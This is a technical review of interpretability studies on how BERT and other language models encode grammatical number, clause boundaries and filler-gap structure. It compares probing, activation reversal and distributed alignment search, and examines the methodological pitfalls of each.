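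Probes distinguished words inside relative clauses from words outside them with over 90% accuracy at every layer above the input representations. But only edits in the middle layers changed the verb as predicted, so probe accuracy did not show at which layers the information affected the verb.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) found a similar gap across 32 models. They trained probes to recover each sentence's grammatical tree and tested whether models with more accurate probes also did better on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probe accuracy explained at most about 5% of the variation in overall scores, and no probe's accuracy significantly predicted performance on subject-verb agreement. It significantly predicted performance on only one grammatical phenomenon, the agreement of words such as "himself". That relationship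 may be a coincidence, because the accuracy of a control probe trained on word meanings also correlated strongly with performance on one of the BLiMP tests.

BERT may still use clause boundaries in its other layers. As with erasure, linear probes may miss what BERT's non-linear layers do with the feature, which Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. The probes may also have read a redundant copy of the feature, a problem that Tucker and colleagues later addressed with dropout.

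When Canby and colleagues tested editing methods on grammatical number, AlterRep was best at balancing changes to the target with preserving the other noun's number in layers 10 to 12, but gradient edits with non-linear probes did better in layers 1 to 9. If clause boundaries resemble number in this respect, the relative-clause effects in layers 5 to 8 appeared where AlterRep may be relatively weak. A null result in those layers or earlier ones could reflect a poor edit.

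Timing is another possible explanation for the results in the last layers. The erasure experiments by Lasri and colleagues suggest that number has reached the verb's position by about layer 8. BERT would need the clause boundary before then to select the right noun, so changing the boundary in later layers would come too late. This explanation fits both sets of results, but testing it would require editing number and the clause boundary in the same sentences.

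### From relative clauses to questions

Relative clauses belong to a larger family of constructions. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked" but comes at the front of its clause. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. "The skater the officers love" also has a gap, after "love". If a network processes these constructions in the same way, an edit learned from one should work on another.

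Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. "I know who the man liked" can end with a full stop, but "I know that the man liked" still needs an object such as "him". They replaced the second sentence's activation along one direction with the value from the first sentence, which should make a full stop more likely than "him". They learned the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises the effect of the swap instead of training a probe.

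They scored each swap by how much it raised the log odds of the new ending over the old one. If "him" was nine times as likely as a full stop before the swap and a full stop was nine times as likely as "him" afterwards, the score is ln(9 × 9), or 4.4. Directions learned from six constructions also worked on the seventh. In single-clause sentences, these scores were significantly higher at every position than on two control tasks, subject-verb agreement and sentences with the same two endings but no filler. Because of the second control, the result doesn't merely reflect a direction that makes full stops more likely.

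The directions transferred unevenly. Relative clauses were the most common construction, but directions learned from them transferred poorly to the others. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to grammatical differences, such as relative clauses attaching to a noun. Even within one construction, switching between "who" and "what" weakened the effect. Directions learned from single-clause sentences also lost much of their effect at the first verb of a two-clause sentence, then regained some of it by the second verb.

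Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rare ones. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, tested this on a small model trained on about 100 million words. They compared questions, which are common, with topicalization, as in "The author, the teacher liked", which is rare. Directions learned and tested on the same construction scored 10.6 and 9.8. Those learned from questions scored 6.2 on topicalization, and those learned from topicalization scored 7.8 on questions. The two constructions seem to share a mechanism, but the directions transferred better from the rare construction to the common one, the opposite of what we would expect from their frequencies. This difference disappeared with further training.

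Linguistic theory can also predict how strongly an edit should work. English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but mostly reject "I know what she hates art and loves", with many cases in between. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) first confirmed that 25 language models show a similar gradient, with scores that correlate with human ratings at 0.54 to 0.80. In three of the models, they then applied directions learned from ordinary embedded questions to 33 of these double-verb phrases. The swaps worked better on phrases where the model's own predictions more clearly favored a gap. General damage would explain a single average effect more easily than this graded pattern, particularly as the directions came from sentences without double-verb phrases.

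### Whether learned directions work on new sentences

DAS fits its directions to the model's output, so they may depend on peculiarities of the training sentences instead of capturing a general feature. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, which studied transfer between fifteen languages. Directions for agreement and for filler-gap sentences transferred across languages, and did so better when the languages had similar grammar. The directions had much less effect when the researchers kept the nouns but scored unrelated endings, such as "dog" and "run". With new endings grammatically linked to the feature, transfer remained mostly above the control level.

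Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used a harder test with entirely new vocabulary and a new sentence template. In Pythia-1b, the directions that DAS learned for filler-gap sentences failed to generalise. This weakens the 2025 study's evidence for a shared direction, because its test sentences used the same kinds of template as its training sentences. The multilingual study is also inconclusive on this point, because it changed only the endings of its sentences.

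Kumon and Yanaka still found evidence of a shared mechanism by replacing the whole output of individual attention heads, which requires no training but is less selective than editing along a single direction. The same three heads mattered across all seven constructions, including relative clauses, and the results held for new vocabulary and templates.

They then multiplied the outputs of these three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy rose or held steady on filler-gap sentences. It also rose on subject-verb agreement, but only where a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads track hierarchical structure in general. But amplifying a head strengthens all the information it carries, so the improvement doesn't show whether the heads encode the clause boundary that Ravfogel and colleagues edited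 in BERT.

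## Reversing the subject's number in BERT

Editing clause boundaries shifted BERT's preference between verb forms in the predicted direction, but BERT still mostly chose the right form. Hao and Linzen edited the subject's number itself and made BERT choose the wrong form in most sentences. They conclude that a linear code for number determines BERT's verb forms, which is a stronger claim than saying the code influences them.

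### Predicting errors instead of guesses

The edit multiplies an activation's coordinate λ along each number direction by 1 − α, so α = 1 erases number by setting the coordinate to zero, and α = 2 reflects it by flipping the coordinate's sign.

Hao and Linzen measured how often BERT preferred the correct verb, "is" or "are". Erasing the subject's number should bring this accuracy to about 50%, while reversing the number should bring it near zero.

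Even a perfect reversal might not reduce accuracy to zero. Before any edit, BERT chose the right form in 91.7% of the sentences. An edit that swapped "is" and "are" in every answer would also correct the other 8.3%, so accuracy would fall only to 8.3%.

The 50% prediction for erasure also depends on the test sentences. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single direction for agreement in each of six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Intact models had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.93, where AUC is the probability that a model rates plural verbs, relative to singular ones, as more likely after a plural subject than after a singular one. Reflecting activations along the direction lowered the AUC to between 0.02 and 0.09, but removing the direction also lowered it far below the chance level of 0.5, to between 0.10 and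 0.24. Every prompt contained an attractor, such as "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets", so once the subject's number was gone, the attractor probably determined the verb's number.

As with the Italian LSTMs, a score below chance is therefore not always evidence of reversal. Hao and Linzen's results are less open to this problem because their test sentences, taken from Ravfogel and colleagues, include some where both nouns have the same number. A model that had lost the subject's number and used the other noun's instead would still get those right.

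### The experiment

Hao and Linzen tested the 12-layer BERT on sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the main verb, such as "The author that the teacher admires is happy". At every layer, they collected 4,000 activations from the subject's position, half singular and half plural, and used iterative nullspace projection to find 2, 4 or 8 directions for number. They tried each of these subspaces with an α of 2, 3 or 5.

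They ran two versions of each edit. The local version changed only the activation at the subject's position, and the global version changed the activations at every position. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh training samples. The main results use eight directions and α = 5, the combination with the largest effect.

| Layer | Sentences | Directions learned at | Positions edited | Accuracy after the edit |
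|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | all | subject | all | 15.4% |
| 8 | all | subject | subject | 57.5% |
| 0 to 6 | subject's number shown once | subject | subject, or all | near zero |
| 10 to 12 | all | subject | subject, or all | no change |
| 12 | all | main verb | main verb, or all | near zero (lowest 7.6%) |

In the first row, BERT went from being right 91.7% of the time to being wrong 84.6% of the time, which general damage can't easily explain. At layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6%, about as low as a perfect reversal would bring it.

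### Sentences that show the number twice

The 57.5% in the second row is an average over two kinds of sentence, though it resembles the result of erasing number. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", so does the verb "admires", which Hao and Linzen call a redundant cue.

In sentences without a redundant cue, editing the subject alone was enough to reverse the main verb in layers 0 to 6, but it had no effect in sentences with one. A mixture of reversed and unchanged verbs can easily produce an average accuracy near 50%. If the edit swapped the two forms in a fraction f of the sentences and changed nothing in the rest, accuracy would be 91.7 − 83.4f, which equals 57.5 when f is 0.41. Someone who saw only this average might conclude that the edit had weakened number everywhere,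 when it may have reversed the verb in about four sentences out of ten.

Editing the subject and the embedded verb together also had no effect on sentences with a redundant cue. Hao and Linzen infer that BERT spreads the subject's number to additional positions when two words show it. This fits the result at layer 8, where editing every position worked. But they don't exempt layer 0 from the null result, and their inference can't explain a failure there. Each activation at layer 0 depends only on its own word and position, so only the subject and the embedded verb can carry the subject's number.

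The problem may be that the directions came from subject nouns. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT relies on separate number codes for nouns and verbs, so an edit along noun directions could make the representation of "author" plural but leave that of "admires" singular. "Admires" might then be enough for BERT to choose "is". Editing the embedded verb along directions learned from verbs would test this.

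### Following number from the subject to the verb

Directions learned at the subject's position had no effect in layers 10 to 12, even when Hao and Linzen applied them at every position. They suspected that the probes could no longer find the right subspace in those layers, so they trained new ones on activations from the main verb's position. Editing only that position at layer 12 then reversed the verb's number almost completely.

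Their explanation needs one refinement, because Lasri and colleagues report that probes can extract nearly all the information about a noun's number at every layer. Probes can therefore still read the number at the subject's position in layers 10 to 12, but BERT no longer takes it from there. It uses the number encoded at the verb's position, along different directions.

Together, the edits show roughly how number information moves from the subject to the verb. When only the subject shows its number, the information stays at the subject's position until about layer 9. By layer 12, the verb's position holds all the information that affects the choice of verb form. The erasure experiments found almost the same pattern, with erasure doing harm at the subject's position up to layer 8 and at the verb's position from layer 9. The two studies used different sentences and different edits, so their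 agreement is good evidence for this route.

The layer-12 result is the least informative about how BERT computes agreement. Only the output step remains after that layer, and the activation at the hidden verb already encodes the word BERT is about to predict, so reversing its number is nearly the same as changing the answer directly. An edit to the subject at layer 0 is more informative, because the changed number has to pass through 12 layers and reach another position before it can affect the verb. Schiffman's directions have the same limitation as the layer-12 edit, because they are at the last word before the verb and in the last eighth of each model's layers.

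Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced how information about the subject's number moves through Pythia-70m, a small transformer that reads from left to right. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a short list of active features chosen from thousands, and replaced the values of single features with their values in the sentence whose subject has the opposite number. When other words separated the subject from the verb, the number information moved to the last word before the verb, either directly or through the word right after the subject. They found no important features anywhere else, even in long relative clauses. This resembles what BERT does with sentences that lack a redundant cue.

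### Retrained models and side effects

A single network might encode number in an unusual way, so Hao and Linzen repeated the main experiment on 25 more BERT models of the same size, each trained from different random starting weights. The results were similar.

To test selectivity, they applied the edit to words that have no grammatical number, which they took to be all words except nouns and verbs. BERT's perplexity on these words did not change. When they used random eight-dimensional subspaces instead, perplexity rose by a factor of 52.8 on average.

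The contrast is striking, but the two edits may differ greatly in size. On average, eight random directions out of 768 hold about 1% of an activation's squared length. With α = 5, an edit along them moves the activation by about

5 × √(8/768) = 0.51

times its own length, which is a large disturbance. The edit along the number directions moves an activation only in proportion to its number coordinates. Words such as "the" and "happy" may have coordinates near zero, in which case the edit hardly touches them and can't do much harm. Hao and Linzen don't report how far either edit moved the activations.

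The control shows that the number subspace is not a general-purpose part of the activation that BERT needs for every word. But it gives little information about nouns and verbs, where the edit is probably largest and might change tense or meaning along with number. A more direct test would edit "author" and check whether BERT still treats it as the same word in every respect except number.

### What each strength can show

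The main results use α = 5, which changes λ to −4λ. If −λ already encodes the opposite number, as Hao and Linzen assume, this edit makes a singular subject four times as plural as reflecting λ to −λ would.

The extra strength matters for the claim that the linear code "determines" agreement. Let M be the amount by which BERT prefers the right verb form, measured as a gap in log-probability, and let s be the share of that gap that comes from the edited subspace. Suppose, as a simplification, that the contributions add up and that each grows in proportion to its coordinates. The edit multiplies the subspace's contribution by 1 − α and leaves the rest alone, so the new gap is

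M′ = (1 − α)sM + (1 − s)M = (1 − αs)M.

The verb reverses when αs is greater than 1, which means when s is greater than 1/α.

| α | λ becomes | Verb reverses if the subspace supplies more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | all of the preference |
| 2 | −λ | a half |
| 3 | −2λ | a third |
| 5 | −4λ | a fifth |

The first row requires a share above 100%, which is possible only if everything else in the sentence favours the wrong verb, as in Schiffman's prompts with an attractor. In the last row, editing a subspace that supplied a quarter of the preference could still reverse the verb. BERT is not linear, so these thresholds are only a rough guide, but they show why a reversal at α = 5 is weaker evidence than one at α = 2. A reversal at α = 5 shows that the subspace can control the verb, while one at α = 2 would also suggest that the subspace, at its ordinary strength, outweighs everything else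 combined.

Hao and Linzen plot all nine combinations of α and subspace size in an appendix but do not list the accuracies. They report that the pattern of results was the same across these settings, but that the effect grew with α and with the number of directions. The edits at α = 2 therefore support the account of where BERT uses number, but the figures of 84.6% incorrect and 7.6% correct come from the strongest setting. The smallest α is 2, so the experiment has no erasure condition to compare with reversal on the same sentences.

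BERT could rely on a linear code for number and still show a weaker effect at α = 2, because eight directions may miss part of that code. Editing more directions had larger effects, which suggests that smaller subspaces do miss part of it. Pushing harder along the eight directions could then compensate for copies of number that the edit leaves unchanged.

Hao and Linzen found larger effects than earlier studies did, and they take the smaller effects as a sign that linear codes were only a minor part of the features involved. The strength of the edit doesn't explain why AlterRep's effects were smaller, because its α of 4 also moves a coordinate on the wrong side from λ to −4λ. But AlterRep changed information about the clause boundary at one position, and Finlayson and colleagues changed one neuron at a time. Neither study tried to reverse the whole code for the subject's number, so their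 small effects don't show that this code is weak.

### Measuring the size of an edit

The value of α alone doesn't show how large an edit is. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of edits that change the language a model writes in, measures the distance moved relative to the length of the original activation:

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖.

The same strength setting produced very different values of ρ in different layers and models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) makes a similar correction by dividing the size of the edit by the typical size of an activation at that layer. Computing ρ for BERT would show whether α = 5 is a small change at layer 0 and a large one at layer 8, or the reverse. It would also put the number subspace and the random subspaces on the same scale.

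Edits often overshoot when researchers choose the strength that works best. In *MoRFI* (2026), the 12 best edits for recovering knowledge that a model had lost in further training moved activations, on average, 1.93 to 4.09 times as far as the training had. With α = 5, Hao and Linzen's edit moves each coordinate by 5λ, 2.5 times the 2λ required for a reflection. Such edits are more likely to move activations outside the natural distribution.

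Testing a range of strengths gives more information than testing one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments in which stronger steering in later layers made a concept steadily more prominent in a model's text. In earlier layers, stronger steering made the concept more prominent at first and then less so, and a single strength could fall on either side of that peak.

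Schiffman instead calculated the smallest edit that would work at each word as the model wrote. The procedure first checks whether "is", "are", "was" and "were" together have enough probability for agreement to matter. If so, it makes a small trial edit, measures how much the preference between singular and plural verbs changes, and calculates the strength that would just reverse that preference. If the preference for plural is −3 and a trial at strength 0.1 raises it by 0.5, it rises by 5 per unit of strength, so a strength slightly above 0.6 should be enough. These minimal edits produced agreement errors in all six models. GPT-2 Medium, for example, wrote "all men is created equal". Calibrating Hao and Linzen's edit in the same way would show how many sentences need more than α = 2.

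### Whether the opposite number is −λ

Even α = 2 assumes that singular and plural lie on opposite sides of zero. Solinsky and Pakhomov found signs of a different arrangement in Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, where nearly all the number features they identified in word representations were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. They conclude that these models mark plural and treat singular as the default, which linguists call a privative system.

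If singular is 0 and plural is some positive value p, multiplying by 1 − α can't turn a singular noun into a plural one, because 0 stays 0 whatever α is. A plural noun becomes singular with α = 1, and α = 2 changes its value to −p, which no ordinary noun has. Accuracy would fall to about 50%, because the edit would reverse every plural subject and leave every singular one unchanged.

BERT doesn't fit this description. If singular and plural subjects are equally common in the test sentences, an overall accuracy of 15.4% means BERT still chose the right verb for at most 30.8% of either group. The edit must have worked in both directions, so the coordinates for singular and plural probably lie on opposite sides of zero in BERT.

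For other models, reflecting around the midpoint between the two averages avoids the assumption. If m is the midpoint, the edit

h′ = h − 2[(h − m)·b]b

exchanges 0 and p just as well as it exchanges −λ and λ. Schiffman's edit during text generation has this form, with the mean activation as m.

The evidence for a privative code is mixed. In sentences with a relative clause, removing Gemma's main plural feature from a plural noun moved the model 56% of the way to its preference after a singular noun, while adding the feature to a singular noun moved it 26% of the way to its preference after a plural noun. In Llama, adding the feature had the larger effect, at 69% compared with 46% for removing it. The method also favours features with non-negative values, so it may split a two-sided direction or show only one half of it.

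### One kind of sentence

All of Hao and Linzen's sentences follow a few templates with a relative clause after the subject, and the verb is always "is" or "are". This uniformity let them separate sentences with a redundant cue from those without one. But they acknowledge that in ordinary text, verb forms may also depend on which words tend to occur together or on what the text is about. A code that controls the verb in these templates might therefore be only one of several influences on it in other text.

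Later studies test a wider range of sentences and verbs, though in other models. Schiffman used five templates, one of them deliberately ungrammatical ("There key near the boxes"). In the same study, edits during text generation also affected verbs that weren't used to find the direction, such as "has" and "have". Solinsky and Pakhomov measured the preference for singular or plural across 367 pairs of verb forms.

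*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why associations between words make it hard to say that a subspace holds all the information about number. In its example, "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Knowing which verb comes next then reveals the verb's number, so the rest of the activation carries 0.88 bits of information about number even if the number subspace is exactly right. Removing that information would require erasing the verb's identity too.

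They break the association by combining the number component of one activation with the remainder of another, chosen independently, and measure how much information each part has about the number of the next word. In an ideal subspace, the number component has all of this information and the remainder has none. Combining activations this way would also be a good test of whether BERT's linear code determines the verb. If it does, the verb should agree with the number component, whatever the remainder. Each component comes from a real activation, so the test doesn't need values such as −4λ.

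Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find one direction that held much of the information about verb number, and editing it controlled the number of the verbs that two language models generated. The same approach failed to control grammatical gender in French. Number may therefore suit this kind of editing unusually well, and Hao and Linzen leave open which other features would give such clear results.

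They also stress that a failed edit can't prove that BERT doesn't use a linear code. Their first attempt at layers 10 to 12 didn't affect the verb, but the same procedure reversed nearly every verb's number at layer 12 once they took the training activations from the right word.

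## Learning which subspace to swap between two sentences

Hao and Linzen's edit can give the number coordinates values that no ordinary sentence produces. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Boguraev and colleagues used on filler-gap sentences, takes the new value from a second sentence instead. It also finds the direction without a probe, by trying swaps between sentences and adjusting the direction until the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. If training succeeds, the direction affects the output, whereas a direction found by a probe may not. But training has optimised the same effect that the researcher wants to use as evidence.

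### Rotating, swapping and rotating back

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to test whether a network follows a particular procedure. The researcher first writes the procedure down as a causal model, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. A model of subject-verb agreement needs only one intermediate variable, the subject's number. The sentence determines the number, and the number determines whether the verb is "is" or "are".

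Suppose the base sentence is "The author near the senators" and the source sentence is "The authors near the senators". In the causal model, giving the base the source's grammatical number changes the answer from "is" to "are". DAS looks for a part of the network's activation that has the same effect when swapped.

A rotation matrix R expresses an activation along new axes, which can lie at any angle to the neurons' own axes. DAS runs the network on both sentences, rotates both activations, overwrites the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates the result back and lets the network finish. If h is the base's activation, s is the source's, and b₁ to bₖ are the axes whose coordinates it swaps, the edited activation is

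h′ = h + Σⱼ ((s − h)·bⱼ) bⱼ.

The edit swaps a single feature direction when k = 1 and copies the whole activation, giving h′ = s, when k equals the number of neurons. The value along each axis comes from a real sentence, but the network may never compute that value together with the rest of the base's activation.

Gradient descent trains only R and leaves the network's weights fixed. The loss is the cross-entropy between the edited network's output and the causal model's answer. For the pair above, this is −log p("are").

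Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters, using a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Its two neurons hold the inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" if the neurons' sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). If some part of the activation holds the first input, replacing that part of the base's activation with the source's should change the output to "true".

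| Edit | Activation | Sum − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.34, 0.94) | −1.20 | false |
| First neuron taken from the source | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26 | false |
| First rotated coordinate taken from the source | (0.60, 1.28) | 0.08 | true |

The network keeps its first input separate, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, so a researcher who swapped only single neurons would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

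### How closely a network matches its causal model

This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. A causal model is an abstraction of a network if every intervention on the matched parts of the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the model's variables. Large networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer. If there are two equally common answers, guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

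Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to output true when the objects match in both pairs or in neither, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and false when they match in only one, as in (A, B, C, C). They hypothesized that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while the best match they found between variables and groups of neurons reached 73%.

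A perfect IIA doesn't establish what the subspace represents. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS also reached 100% for a causal model with one variable for negation and another for whether one word entails a second, as "taxi" entails "car". But Geiger and colleagues could split the entailment subspace into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. At that layer, BERT may have stored the two words without comparing them yet. The same test on the small network gave an IIA of about 51%, so its subspace did represent equality rather than the objects.

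They also applied DAS to untrained networks, which should contain no procedure to find. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a larger random network contains more accidental mechanisms that the search can find. This is a serious concern for language models, which have thousands of numbers in each activation.

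### Boundless DAS

In ordinary DAS, the researcher chooses k, and an activation with 1,024 entries would need a separate search for each possible value. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size of the subspace trainable. Their method, boundless DAS, gives rotated coordinate i a swap weight

mᵢ = σ((i − l)/β) · σ((u − i)/β),

where l and u are trainable boundaries and σ again squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. A weight of 0 keeps the base's value and 1 takes the source's. Training gradually lowers β, which pushes the weights towards 1 between the boundaries and 0 elsewhere, and the final test rounds them.

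Wu and colleagues used it on Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters, which had to say "yes" only if a price lay between two given amounts. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Two causal models reached an IIA of at least 85%, one that checks the price against the lower limit and one that checks it against both limits. Causal models that compute the midpoint of the range, or treat the range as a single variable, peaked at about 72%, compared with roughly 60% for a random rotation. The result favours separate checks of the limits. IIA sometimes exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy, which Wu and colleagues attribute to swaps that put the model in a better state.

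### DAS against six other ways to choose a direction

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared DAS with other methods on 29 grammatical tasks in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They turned an older set of grammar tests into templates that generate pairs of sentence openings. In the agreement task above, both openings contain "senators", so a swap can't succeed by changing the attractor. Two more tasks place a relative clause between subject and verb, three use "himself" and "themselves", and one uses "he" and "she". The rest cover other constructions, including filler-gap sentences.

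Each method had 400 training pairs and supplied one direction, and all used the DAS formula with k = 1 to make the swap.

- DAS trains the direction to produce the source's answer.
- The linear probe uses its weights as the direction.
- The mean difference is the line between the average activations of the two classes, here singular and plural.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts that line for how the neurons vary together.
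- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the labels.
- K-means splits the activations into two clusters, also without labels, and uses the line between their centres.
- A random direction serves as the baseline.

The score is the rise in log odds that Boguraev and colleagues also used. For turning "is" into "are", it is

log [ p(is)/p(are) before the swap × p(are)/p(is) after it ].

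A score of 0 means no effect. At each layer, Arora and colleagues kept the highest score from any part of the sentence, then averaged these scores over layers, since the number must be stored somewhere at every layer to reach the output.

The table gives some results for the one-billion-parameter model, on 100 new pairs per task. The last column is for whole-state patching, which copies the source's entire activation at one layer and position.

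| Task | DAS | Probe | Mean difference | PCA | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is"/"are" after a prepositional phrase | 5.81 | 4.78 | 3.86 | 0.36 | 4.91 |
| "is"/"are" after "that hated the manager" | 6.62 | 5.23 | 4.24 | 0.36 | 5.51 |
| "is"/"are" after "that the customers hated" | 5.30 | 4.75 | 3.72 | 0.38 | 4.44 |
| "any"/"some" after "No" or "The" | 10.51 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 4.41 |
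| "While the students dressed(,) the comedian who told bad jokes" | 22.09 | 2.33 | 1.82 | 1.81 | 3.20 |
| Average of all 29 tasks | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 2.07 | 4.23 |

DAS had the highest average in all nine models, followed by the probe and the mean difference, but its lead on verb agreement was small. PCA and k-means did badly on agreement, probably because the subjects differ in meaning as well as grammatical number, so number isn't what varies most.

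LDA averaged only 0.29 in this model. It may share the weakness that Emneby and colleagues found in probes with no penalty on large weights. Arora and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since tuning the penalty raised their probe's score from 1.72 to 2.70 in Pythia-70m, although they did not establish why.

The agreement figures need correcting. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that the benchmark's released code mixes up the base's and the source's word positions, so it reads the wrong word when the two openings differ in length. This affects 19 of the 29 tasks, including every agreement task. They fixed the code and reran those tasks on the five models with up to 410 million parameters. The mean-difference method's score rose from 58–78% of whole-state patching's score to 96–98%, and the probes reached 96–100%. DAS still scored higher than every other method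 on all 19 tasks.

### A control with meaningless answers

Some of DAS's lead could come from its flexibility, because it is the only one of the seven methods that uses the model's output. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated each task with arbitrary answers, so the swap had to switch between "dog" and "give" instead of, say, "he" and "she". Swapping a grammatical feature should not cause this switch, so any success shows what the search can force the model to do.

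They subtracted this control score from the real one and called the result selectivity, although it doesn't measure whether the swap leaves other features unchanged. In the model with one billion parameters, this subtraction lowered DAS's average from 10.74 to 3.34, below the probe's 4.24. DAS also found effects in an untrained copy of the model.

The control is not entirely neutral for agreement. Subtracting the control score raises the probe's score on the prepositional-phrase task from 4.78 to 6.26, which can happen only if some swaps moved "dog" and "give" the opposite way from their assigned labels. "Give" is a plural verb form, so changing the subject's number may well affect it. The adjusted scores show that DAS can force arbitrary answers, but they don't show that the probe finds grammatical number better than DAS does.

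Arora and colleagues also used DAS to trace features through the layers. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" allows "any" to follow "landed". The one-billion-parameter model passes the negation from "No" to "that" in early layers, then to "has", and finally to the main verb. At first in training, the negation moved directly to the end of the sentence, but by step 3,000 it passed through the intermediate words.

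### When one direction moves the output more than the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as much as whole-state patching, depending on the size of the model. This is surprising because copying the whole activation also copies everything along the learned direction, so one would expect it to have at least as large an effect. In the sentence about the comedian, the DAS score corresponds to multiplying the odds by about four billion, while patching in the source's real activation multiplies them by about 25.

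Their explanation starts with a proof that holds to first order, meaning that it treats the output as changing in proportion to the activation. Let z be the log odds of "are" over "is", let Δ = s − h be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of z, which gives the change in z per unit of movement along each axis. Moving the activation by v then changes z by w·v. Whole-state patching moves it by Δ and has the effect w·Δ. A swap along direction b moves it by (Δ·b)b and has the effect (w·b)(Δ·b). For a complete set of perpendicular directions, the separate movements add up to Δ, so the effects add up as well:

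Σⱼ (w·bⱼ)(Δ·bⱼ) = w·Δ.

Swapping one direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole representation only if the effects of the remaining directions sum to a negative number. This can happen even if DAS hasn't isolated the feature from others that oppose it, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose the two sentences differ only in the first coordinate, so that Δ = (1, 0), and the output responds equally to both coordinates, so that w = (1, 1).

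| What the edit swaps | Movement | Effect on z |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction in which the sentences differ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between Δ and w | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
| The direction perpendicular to the halfway one | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |

The second row isolates the feature perfectly and has the same effect as swapping the whole activation. The halfway direction has a larger effect because it also moves the activation by 0.35 along the second coordinate, where the sentences don't differ. The negative effect in the last row only offsets this extra movement, so no feature of the sentence opposes the change.

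If all pairs share the same two directions, at an angle θ to each other, swapping along the direction halfway between them has the largest effect, ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of swapping the whole vector. This ratio is 1.21 at 45°. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output, on tasks with one fixed pair of answers. At that angle, the ratio can reach 3.3. Swapping along the mean difference should have the same effect as swapping the whole vector, and it nearly does on the corrected benchmark.

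### Changing only the objective

DAS tends towards the halfway direction because its cross-entropy loss keeps falling as "are" becomes more probable, even after the edited network favours "are" more strongly than it does for a real plural subject. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore trained DAS again from the same random starting directions with a different loss, the squared difference between the swap's effect and the total effect T, which is the change in z when the whole source sentence replaces the base. This loss penalises overshooting.

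The first test used the last layer's activation at the last position, called the readout. Only the output step follows it, so whole-state patching there has exactly the effect T. The experiment covered 90 tasks and 14 models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than T, and the median effect for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. With squared error, the median distance from T was 3.0%.

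The exceptions support this explanation. Nearly all the cases where cross-entropy could have exceeded T but didn't came from sentences in which the answer to be replaced was "ever". The models already gave "ever" a probability below 1%. Lowering that probability further would raise the log odds a lot but hardly reduce the cross-entropy, which is what training minimized.

In the agreement tasks, CausalGym's subjects often differ in meaning as well as number, as "senators" and "minister" do. DAS may beat swapping the whole activation because it leaves out the difference in meaning, which may favour the original verb. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that differ only in number. On these pairs, DAS exceeded T in all 84 combinations of the six number tasks and 14 models. The median for each model was between 1.20 and 2.14 times T, about the same as before. Changing only the noun's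 meaning had no effect on average.

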